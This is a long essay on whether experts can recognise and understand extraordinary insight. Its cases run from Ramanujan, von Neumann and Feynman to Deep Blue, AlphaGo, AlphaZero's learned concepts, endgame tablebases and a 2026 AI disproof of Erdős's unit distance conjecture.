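Hardy once visited Ramanujan when he was ill in Putney, in London, and remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, seemed rather dull. Ramanujan replied that it was very interesting, because it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways:

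1729 = 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³

People usually tell this as a story about instant insight, but Ono and Trebat-Leder (2015), in *The 1729 K3 Surface*, show that he had known the number for years. In 1913 he published an identity that produces solutions of this kind:

(6A² − 4AB + 4B²)³ = (3A² + 5AB − 5B²)³ + (4A² − 4AB + 6B²)³ + (5A² − 5AB − 3B²)³

If A = 2 and B = −1, this becomes 36³ = (−3)³ + 30³ + 27³. Dividing each number by 3 gives 12³ = (−1)³ + 10³ + 9³, which rearranges to 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³, the two sums that equal the taxi's number. Ramanujan had written the equation in a notebook before he came to England, and he used it as an example in questions he set for a journal in 1915. Bernard Frénicle de Bessy had noticed it in 1657. Comparing the 66 sums of pairs of the first eleven cubes is enough to confirm that no smaller number works.

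Hardy then asked the same question about fourth powers. Ramanujan thought for a moment and said he knew no obvious example and supposed the first must be very large. The first is 635,318,657. He had apparently not prepared for this problem, and he gave a sensible guess, as another good mathematician might have.

The number 1729 also appears on a page of Ramanujan's "lost notebook", a pile of loose sheets. ThatsMaths' *Ramanujan's Astonishing Knowledge of 1729* (2016) treats this page as the explanation of his remark, but Emory University (2015) dates it to a year after the conversation. What it contains is more surprising than the taxi story. Fermat's last theorem implies that two positive cubes never add up to a cube, and Ramanujan had a method for generating endless cases that miss by exactly 1:

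| *x* | *y* | *z* | *x*³ + *y*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | *z*³ + 1 |
| 135 | 138 | 172 | *z*³ − 1 |
| 11,161 | 11,468 | 14,258 | *z*³ + 1 |

Each new number in the first three columns is 82 times the sum of the previous two, minus the number before them. Applying the rule backwards from the top row gives −9, 12 and 10, which lead back to 1729 because 9³ + 10³ = 12³ + 1³ = 1729. Ono, who has spent much of his career on Ramanujan, told Plus in *Ramanujan surprises again* that nobody had suspected Ramanujan of thinking about anything related to Fermat's theorem. Anyone can check the rule, but ThatsMaths leaves open how Ramanujan found the formulas behind it.

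### Eighty-two years to a theory

In January 1920, three months before he died, Ramanujan wrote to Hardy about some "very interesting functions" that he called mock theta functions. An ordinary theta function is an infinite sum such as

θ(*t*) = 1 + 2e^(−π*t*) + 2e^(−4π*t*) + 2e^(−9π*t*) + …

where the multiples of π*t* are the square numbers. It has a symmetry that is far from obvious, θ(1/*t*) = √*t* × θ(*t*). For example, the sum at *t* = ¼ is exactly twice the sum at *t* = 4. Mathematicians call functions with symmetries of this kind modular.

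Theta functions, written in terms of a complex number *q*, are defined only when *q* is inside a circle of radius 1, and they grow without bound as *q* approaches certain points on the circle. Ramanujan's new functions, which he called mock theta functions, do the same. Near each of these points, a mock theta function differs from some ordinary theta function by a bounded amount, but no single theta function stays that close to it at all of them. *Transformation of Third Order Mock Theta Functions and New q-Series Identities* (2025) restates his conditions in modern form. Ramanujan gave Hardy a long list of examples but no exact definition.

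Other mathematicians could soon tell that he had found something. By the later 1930s G. N. Watson had proved most of the letter's assertions and found three more functions of the same kind, but nobody could explain why such functions existed or what they had in common. Sander Zwegers supplied a general theory in his doctoral thesis, *Mock Theta Functions*, which he finished in 2002 and posted online in 2008. He showed that the sum of a mock theta function and a second function, which he built from an integral of ordinary theta functions, has the missing symmetry. Kathrin Bringmann and Ono then used this work to define mock theta functions precisely.

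Even the experts needed time to see how much Zwegers had done. Bruce Berndt, who has spent decades studying Ramanujan's notebooks, was on the thesis committee. In the oral history *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (2012), he recalls that he thought the thesis was great but didn't realise what it would lead to.

The 82 years between the letter and the thesis reflect more than how far ahead Ramanujan was. Nobody could question him after he died in April 1920, and the lost notebook, which contained more of this work, sat largely unread until George Andrews came across it in 1976 (the date Rationale gives). Berndt also points out that Ramanujan did not try to define the functions in the modern way. He probably didn't have Zwegers's theory, so later mathematicians were both catching up with what he knew and explaining something he had found but not fully explained to himself.

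### Von Neumann: faster or different?

Ramanujan's colleagues were puzzled about where his results came from. Von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, computers and the atomic bomb, usually astonished people by how quickly he reached his results. In *The Legend of John von Neumann*, his former assistant, the mathematician Paul Halmos (1973), divided heroes into those who are like the rest of us "but very much more so" and those with an extra-human spark, a division close to Kac's. Halmos put von Neumann firmly in the first group.

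Halmos gives the example of a lecture in which von Neumann mentioned that two distinctions led to four possibilities, and paused to wonder whether all four could occur. His listeners knew the subject and could check each case in about two seconds, or all four in about ten seconds with some fumbling. Von Neumann said yes after two seconds and went on, and he was two sentences further before they caught up. He was about five times faster at a task that everyone in the room could do. But if a lecturer works that fast and doesn't wait, an hour's lecture can contain five hours' work for the audience, and people who could have followed each step will lose track of the argument.

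The most famous story about von Neumann's speed involves a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? The easy solution is that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. When he answered instantly, the questioner assumed he knew this trick, but von Neumann said he had summed the infinite series. That is less superhuman than it sounds, because the fly's first leg is 12 miles, each later leg is a fifth of the one before, and the standard formula gives 12 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 15.

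Halmos warns that many of these stories are "undocumented and unverifiable", and at least one differs between tellings. In his version, a young scientist at a weapons-testing ground secretly worked out the answers to three problems, taking half a day over the last, then called out each answer just before von Neumann reached it. Von Neumann was upset until the scientist confessed. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957), the joke takes place at a party after a week's preparation, and von Neumann sulks for weeks. If either version is true, even von Neumann mistook hidden preparation for a faster mind.

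Hans Bethe reportedly made the most extreme remark, that he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man". Blair quotes it without a date or an occasion. Bethe knew von Neumann at Los Alamos and was a good judge, but he may have been joking, and he said only that he had wondered.

The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote that when he talked with his friend von Neumann, he always felt that "only he [von Neumann] was fully awake" and that he himself was halfway in a dream. The blog post *Halfway in a dream* (2012) traces this to page 46 of Wigner's *Philosophical Reflections and Syntheses*. Wigner had just speculated that animals may perceive everything as if in a dream, so he was placing animals, himself and von Neumann on one scale of wakefulness, which suggests a very large difference of degree.

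In his memoirs, *The Recollections of Eugene P. Wigner*, told to a co-writer, Wigner said that nobody he knew, including Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, had a mind as quick and acute as von Neumann's. Yet he thought Einstein's understanding was deeper, and in a longer extract in *On John von Neumann* he also called Einstein's mind more penetrating and more original. If Wigner was right, speed alone did not determine who understood most. An unnamed colleague of Einstein and von Neumann told Blair that Einstein was slow and would think about something for years, while von Neumann solved a problem right away or not at all, though Blair adds that von Neumann spent much longer on problems he cared about.

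Von Neumann also had surprising gaps in his knowledge. He once asked what a rectangle with arrows on its sides meant, though most graduate students knew it as a standard way of drawing a torus, or doughnut shape. He worked extremely hard, often writing at home at night or at dawn. Halmos attributed his greatness to clarity of thought, which everyone has some of the time, and not to speed or memory.

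### Feynman's box of tools

In *A Different Box of Tools*, Feynman attributes part of his reputation to knowing how to differentiate under the integral sign, a method that universities did not teach much. He learned it from a college calculus textbook that his high-school physics teacher, tired of his talking in class, gave him to study at the back of the classroom.

Suppose somebody is stuck on the integral of (x² − 1)/ln x from 0 to 1. The method is to replace the exponent 2 with a variable *a*, call the integral *I*(*a*), and differentiate with respect to *a*. This cancels the ln x and leaves the integral of xᵃ, which is 1/(*a* + 1). Since *I*(0) = 0, *I*(*a*) = ln(*a* + 1), and the original integral, *I*(2), is ln 3.

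Students at MIT and Princeton brought Feynman an integral only after the standard techniques they had learned, such as contour integration, had failed. Feynman had never learned contour integration, but this rarely showed, because people brought him problems that their methods couldn't solve and his might. He therefore looked much better at integrals in general than he was.

Other physicists thought no such explanation could account for Feynman's research. Sidney Coleman, a theorist who knew him at Caltech, told Gleick, in *Genius*, that Feynman's way of working was "absolutely out of the grasp of understanding" and that each next step seemed to come from divine revelation. Feynman's colleague Murray Gell-Mann used to joke that the method was to write down the problem, think very hard, and write down the answer.

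In at least one case, a colleague later found the work behind an answer that Feynman seemed to produce instantly. At a seminar in the 1960s, the astrophysicist Willy Fowler proposed that quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, were supermassive stars. Feynman stood up at once and said that general relativity would make such stars unstable. The claim needed a subtle calculation, and Fowler thought Feynman was talking nonsense. Feynman had written a hundred pages on the problem years before the seminar but never published them.

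Feynman's own account deserves some suspicion too. After Feynman's death, Gell-Mann complained that he had spent much time and energy generating anecdotes about himself. The story that he had learned from a different textbook is charming and modest, and it may also be good showmanship. It explains how he solved some integrals, but that doesn't mean it explains everything he did.

Feynman's most important work is a better test of whether others could understand how he thought. In 1948 he presented a new way of calculating how light and matter interact to a small meeting that included Niels Bohr and Dirac. They could not follow him, and Bohr came to the blackboard and lectured him on basic quantum mechanics. Kac thought nobody could emulate a magician, but by the late 1950s physicists everywhere were using Feynman's diagrams to calculate as he did.

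This did not teach them to invent the next method. Coleman complained that he could not tell where Feynman was going while the work was unfinished, and finished diagrams don't help with that. Coleman also said that Feynman spent a lot of time on dead ends, and that people would have thought him a brilliant near-crank if he had been slower. Some of Feynman's leaps that looked like revelation were wrong, but he was quick enough to try others.

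## Chess and Go programs in the eyes of champions

A game of chess or Go settles within hours whether a surprising idea was insight or luck, while physicists could argue for years about one of Feynman's leaps. Programs now beat the best players at both games. Because players record every move, a stronger program can later check whether a move that astonished a champion was good.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

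In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a six-game match against Deep Blue. He had beaten an earlier version the year before, and he won the first game. In the second he offered two pawns as bait, a trap that had worked on other programs, as his aide Mig Greengard explains in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). Deep Blue did not take the pawns and made quiet moves that prevented his counterattack.

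The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, quoted by Klint Finley in a 2012 Wired article, called this "an incredibly refined move". Kasparov thought it too refined for a computer and suggested that a human had intervened during the game. He easily saw that the move was good, and Seirawan could explain its purpose in a sentence. Kasparov was wrong about the cause because the move didn't fit his firm idea of what computers could do.

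IBM's conduct after the match made it easier for Kasparov to suspect that a grandmaster had secretly helped Deep Blue. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that the company refused a rematch, dismantled the machine, and released its detailed logs only afterwards. Kasparov kept accusing IBM of cheating for nearly 20 years, according to Gobet and Sala's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019). The best evidence against the accusation came from better software, which showed that a computer could find such moves without a grandmaster's help. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that later programs, given enough time, find practically every move Deep Blue played.

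Campbell also says that Deep Blue was losing the first game and had calculated how to hold out as long as possible, but switched to a terrible move at the last second. Its team then resigned. He says a bug had made the program choose at random, and he heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. The statistician Nate Silver, who published the story in 2012, argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence.

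The evidence for this famous example of a champion seeing depth in a fault is thin. Campbell offered it as a theory and said that only Kasparov could confirm it. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Some retellings, including Finley's and one by TIME, also confuse the two games and blame the bug for the refined move in game two, although the programmers had fixed the bug by then.

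The end of the second game is a better example. Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw, but Kasparov resigned. Other players found the draw that night. Greengard says Kasparov would have looked for such a chance against a human, but he was sure the computer would never have allowed it. He could not believe an opponent would "play like God, then play like an idiot" in one game.

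His assumption was usually a good one. Campbell recalls that Deep Blue's programmers often saw it choose a move that looked plainly wrong, suspected a bug, and found after a long investigation that every other move was worse. As the programs improved, strange moves were almost always good ones. Someone who has learned to assume this will be right nearly every time but won't be able to recognize the rare strange move that really is a mistake.

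Campbell attributes the surprises to moves that human players overlook rather than to any great insight on the machine's part. Good players, he says, have something like censors, which rule out most moves before the player thinks about them. The censors save a huge amount of time but occasionally rule out the best move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and didn't need such censors, so it could find moves that a grandmaster would never have considered but might call beautiful in hindsight.

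### Move 37

Kasparov thought a human had chosen one of Deep Blue's moves. In 2016, a Go program made a move that nobody attributed to a human. *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from that week, remarks that an accusation like Kasparov's would now be absurd.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and computers played it badly for decades. Experts expected that a computer would need at least another ten years to beat a professional, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Opinion was still divided before its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the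 International Go Federation, gave the two sides an equal chance (Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). AlphaGo won 4–1.

The 37th move of the second game was a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but teachers advised against it on the fifth because it lets the opponent take too much solid territory along the side. One English-language commentator called it very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind, also found it odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes a report in which he said, "It's not a human move," and kept repeating that it was beautiful.

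Later commentators broadly agreed with him. Black gave up territory at the side in exchange for influence over the centre, a common trade in Go whose value players had misjudged in this case. Move 37 therefore failed the test of prediction and, for most experts, briefly failed the test of recognition, but they understood its general purpose fairly soon. Nobody at the board could calculate far enough ahead to prove that the move was good, but Lee couldn't have proved that about many of his own moves either.

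DeepMind first trained part of AlphaGo on human games to predict what a human would play, and this part estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) also reports this figure. AlphaGo chose the move anyway because training against itself and looking ahead had led it to give the move a high value.

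The 1 in 10,000 figure is less extraordinary than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were still empty, and if nearly all of them each had a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, together they would account for up to 3% of human moves. A human might therefore make some equally unlikely move as often as once in 30 turns, though nearly all of those moves would be blunders. This move was remarkable because it was good even though so few people would consider it, and the figure doesn't measure how good a move is.

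In the fourth game Lee made a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and the program replied so badly that he won. Analysts later concluded that the move would have failed against a correct reply.

### How professionals changed their play

Players could soon study with programs of AlphaGo's strength at home. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how this affected human play. They used KataGo, a very strong program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. A move's score was 100 minus the percentage points by which it lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move. If the best move gave a 55% chance and the actual move gave 52%, the score was 97.

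The quality of professional play barely rose in the 66 years before 2016, then rose sharply. In each game, the researchers also identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move tended to come earlier after the new programs arrived.

We can use their results to compare these new moves with all the others. The figures below are differences in winning chances, in percentage points, relative to a familiar move played before the programs arrived.

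| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Playing a new move instead of a familiar one used to lose a player about 0.6 points, and now loses about 0.1. New moves have improved more than familiar ones, but on average they still aren't better.

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. But when Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players have little memorised play to rely on. These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that players could say why the new moves are better, since someone can develop good judgement from thousands of examples without being able to explain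 it.

A natural experiment supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did.

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. Gobet and Sala quote him as saying that after thousands of years "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, a newer version that had learned without any human games, beat that version 89 games to 11.

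The history of the game makes Ke's verdict look too harsh. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first moves of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the change was brief and much smaller than the one young Japanese professionals brought about in the 1930s. The main families of openings are still the ones players settled on during the 20th century. If humans had been completely wrong, a program that taught itself from nothing should have opened quite differently, but it didn't. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play would have looked totally alien to players in feudal Japan but was not necessarily revolutionary to those of 2016.

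Brinkmann and colleagues describe a similar result for later moves. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program like AlphaGo Zero, and the more recent the game, the more often the program chose the same move as the human. Most of those players died long before anyone built such a program, so they can't have copied it. They slowly approached the same answers by playing one another.

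The two findings about recent play are consistent. Beheim mostly studied the first two moves, which professionals still choose from a short list, while Shin and colleagues found players departing from the known sequences somewhat later.

### A blind spot that an amateur could use

By the usual measure of skill, the gap between these programs and people is enormous. In the Elo rating system, a player who is *D* points weaker than an opponent should score on average

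1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and says that no human has exceeded 3,900. With *D* = 1,285, even the best human should win only about one game in 1,600.

In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play. He had learned his method from another program, which researchers had trained solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. The method is to slowly surround a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones while making diversionary moves elsewhere. A human of modest ability would see the danger, but KataGo didn't react until it was too late. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, which made the original method much less effective. In 2024, however, researchers reported that newly trained attacking programs could still get past each of the three defences they tried.

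A program can be far above human level on average and below it in particular positions. An Elo rating may not reflect those weaknesses, because it describes results against opponents who play normally. Kasparov was wrong to assume that a program strong enough to play the refined move could not also miss a simple draw. People who watched AlphaGo would have been wrong to make the same kind of assumption, though they would have had even better grounds for it.

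### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, which learned chess as well as Go. It started with the rules and a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that were initially random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses these to look ahead, which gives it a better move than the network's first guess. It plays both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the moves chosen by looking ahead and its estimates are closer to the actual result. After millions of games, the network's first guesses are very good, and looking ahead still improves on them.

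Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess could name much of what they saw, such as how readily it pushed the pawns at the edges of the board. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, said in 2019 that his "hero AlphaZero" had made his style of play very different. But Bilalić and colleagues, who analysed over 11.6 million moves by elite players, found that the new kind of program had so far brought no clear gain in the quality of play. Chess players may have had less left to learn than Go players, because they had been training with stronger-than-human software for about twenty years.

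In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human ideas in the network itself. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was one of the researchers. The researchers tried to predict each idea, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe a king is, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others.

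The method worked for many ideas, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The predictions were poor at first but improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's values for the pieces, relative to a pawn, also approached those that beginners learn.

Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He said that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp, and the version at 64,000 steps was better at judging attacks on the king. A coach might describe a talented child's progress in the same terms. Kramnik's description also fits the scores, since the 32,000-step version had won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version.

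But the latest version in Kramnik's comparison had completed about an eighth of the training. Later in training, some human ideas fitted the network less well. For instance, an older chess program's formula for threats became easier to predict from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network as it improved, then harder as it became very strong. The researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in the network's later layers. And even if an idea can be predicted from the numbers, it may not influence the choice of move.

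AlphaZero also took a different route to mastery than humans did. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. Before 1800, human players overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares, and their choices were equivalent to 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the 20th century, that figure had risen to about 3.7.

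A strong program's preferences may not reflect any insight into the game. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, one with a knight and one with a pawn, and grandmasters consider them about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four separate training runs. In two, the network ended up giving the knight move a probability of around 90%, and in the other two it gave the pawn move nearly as much. The preference seems to have been an accident of training, but a grandmaster who had seen only one run might have spent weeks looking for a flaw in the other reply.

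### Teaching four grandmasters

Researchers have found human ideas in AlphaZero. It may also have ideas that humans lack, and people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to people.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero had looked ahead along one good line of play and one worse line. Let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the lists of numbers inside the network at the same depth on the good and the worse line. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few of them as possible different from zero, such that

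*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *v* · *z* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If one *v* satisfies this in many positions, it may represent something that AlphaZero's good plans have in common, and the researchers called it a concept.

Most candidates were not useful because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers kept only those they could teach by example to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games expressed them just as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

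Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, took part. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
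|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the pawn move leaves a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and correctly explained what it provoked. Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but using one to prepare the other so far in advance was new.

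But the grandmasters called one plan "not natural" and said another was hard to spot even when they had seen the answer. Their scores fell for two of the 13 concepts and stayed the same for three. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their habits more.

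The experiment is small and had no control group that solved the second set of puzzles without studying the first. The players may just have learned to look for odd moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though top grandmasters do that anyway. The statistics also look weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors, which is reasonable but far from overwhelming evidence.

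A more important limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved easy to teach to a weaker program. The experiment suggests that people can learn some AlphaZero concepts that are absent from human games, but it doesn't show how many.

It also suggests that people can learn such ideas before anyone has put them into words. The researchers describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that this description may miss much of it. The description would not help anyone find the move. The players learned the concept from examples, much as a student might learn the methods of one of Kac's magicians.

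### A win in 517 moves

In every case discussed so far, experts could say something sensible about why a good move was good. They can't do this for some chess endings, even though the correct play is known with certainty.

Deep Blue carried a database with the exact result of every position that had five or fewer pieces on the board, and of some with six. Chess players call such a database an endgame tablebase. A computer builds one by working backwards from the end of the game:

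1. List every possible arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each side to move.
2. Mark every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
3. Mark a position as won if the player to move has at least one move that leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to one already marked as won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

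The number of repetitions also shows how long each win takes. When a capture leaves fewer pieces, the computer looks up the result in the smaller tablebase it has already made. The procedure uses only the rules of chess and a great deal of memory, without any judgement about the game. Counting mirror images, there are about half a million arrangements with three pieces and about six trillion with seven different pieces.

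People can master some of what these tables contain. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended using a tablebase. Textbooks considered this ending easy, but Browne failed to win in the 50 moves he was allowed. The computer kept playing defences that looked wrong to him. After studying the ending he tried again from a different position, and won the rook on the 50th move.

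The larger tables hold wins that seem beyond this kind of study. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position, with a king, queen and knight against a king, rook, bishop and knight, in which a forced win takes 517 moves to reach the first decisive capture or mate. Under normal tournament rules the defender could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. For hundreds of moves the pieces move around the board with no progress that a human can see. The chess writer Tim Krabbé had said of an earlier win of more than 200 moves that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the game the day before.

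This play is skilled but shows none of the usual signs of skill. Masters can remember real positions at a glance because they know familiar arrangements of pieces, but that knowledge is little help here because these positions don't resemble any from real games. If someone secretly replaced one of the middle moves with a blunder, an expert watching would probably not notice. So without the table to hand, an observer can neither understand the win nor recognize the skill in it.

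The reason for each move is that it brings the win one move closer. This explanation is true and complete, and someone with enough time could verify it by following every alternative, but they would learn nothing from it about the next move. There may be a shorter explanation that nobody has found yet, as there was for much of queen against rook. Or there may be none, and the moves may be right only because of how trillions of positions happen to connect. In that case a much smarter mind could not explain them to us either, because it could add nothing to what is in the table.

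Yet people don't think of tablebases as magic, because they know how a computer makes them. Tablebases are also a poor model for most of what an intelligent agent might do. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by around 60, and a full game has 32 pieces, so no computer could list them all. Deep Blue and AlphaZero had no such list for most of the game and had to judge positions they could not calculate to the end. People have been able to understand much more of their play than of the moves in tablebases.

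## Two AI results in mathematics that experts could follow, 2026

A mathematical proof consists of reasons, unlike a chess program's moves, so specialists can hope to follow even a surprising one. In 2026 AI models refuted two famous conjectures, one in geometry in May and one in algebra in July. Mathematicians soon checked and explained both counterexamples, and several then said that the ideas behind them were not new. Nearly everyone who said so had already seen the answer, so their judgment deserves some suspicion.

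### How many pairs can be one unit apart?

In 1946 Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, asked for the greatest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are marked on a large sheet of paper. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*.

Erdős improved on the simple grid by using a longer distance within it. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 other grid points. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance one, which makes nearly 8*n* pairs. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by 17, the next prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, doubles the neighbours to 32. But these primes keep getting bigger, so the grid has to grow quickly,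 and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected that, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted this. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs.

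### Enlarging the number system

Nine mathematicians who had checked the proof published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The easiest way to understand it is to treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The prime 5 then splits into two mirror-image factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5. That number lies exactly one unit from zero, because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős used many primes that split this way to get his many unit distances.

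OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field is a system of numbers in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and its degree is how many fractions we need to specify one of its members. The numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In the simplified version, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take a suitable field of degree 2*f* in which one ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into *f* pairs of mirror-image factors.
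2. Each pair offers a separate choice of factors, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*. Enough of them lead to numbers exactly one unit from zero, which we can use as steps.
3. Collect the numbers in the field whose size and denominator stay within certain limits, and plot each as a point in the plane. A step from one of these points often lands on another. On average, each point has at least *c*^*f* neighbours at distance one, for some fixed *c* > 1.
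4. The number of points, *n*, is at most *C*^*f* for some fixed *C*. If *c* were 2 and *C* were 1,000, for example, *c*^*f* would be at least *n*^0.1, and the number of pairs would be roughly *n*^1.1.

The hard part is keeping *c* and *C* fixed while *f* grows. In most fields of high degree, the thin spread of the numbers cancels the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, that avoid this problem.

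The true ε is far smaller than 0.1. In the simplified proof it is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n*^(1+ε) doesn't reach 2*n* until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, a Princeton number theorist and one of the nine, found a much larger value in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives this value as 0.014, with which *n*^(1+ε) reaches 2*n* at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

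### What was old and what was needlessly hard

The nine mathematicians attribute the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to three earlier sources. Golod and Shafarevich supplied the towers. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used primes that split to produce one number with special properties, whereas the new proof needs a huge supply of such numbers. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. High-degree fields are a natural thing to try in those problems, which involve many dimensions, but Erdős's problem is set in a flat plane.

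Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the model's paper does not cite this history properly. If a human had left it out, readers would assume that the author had not known it and had thought of the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model trained on the literature.

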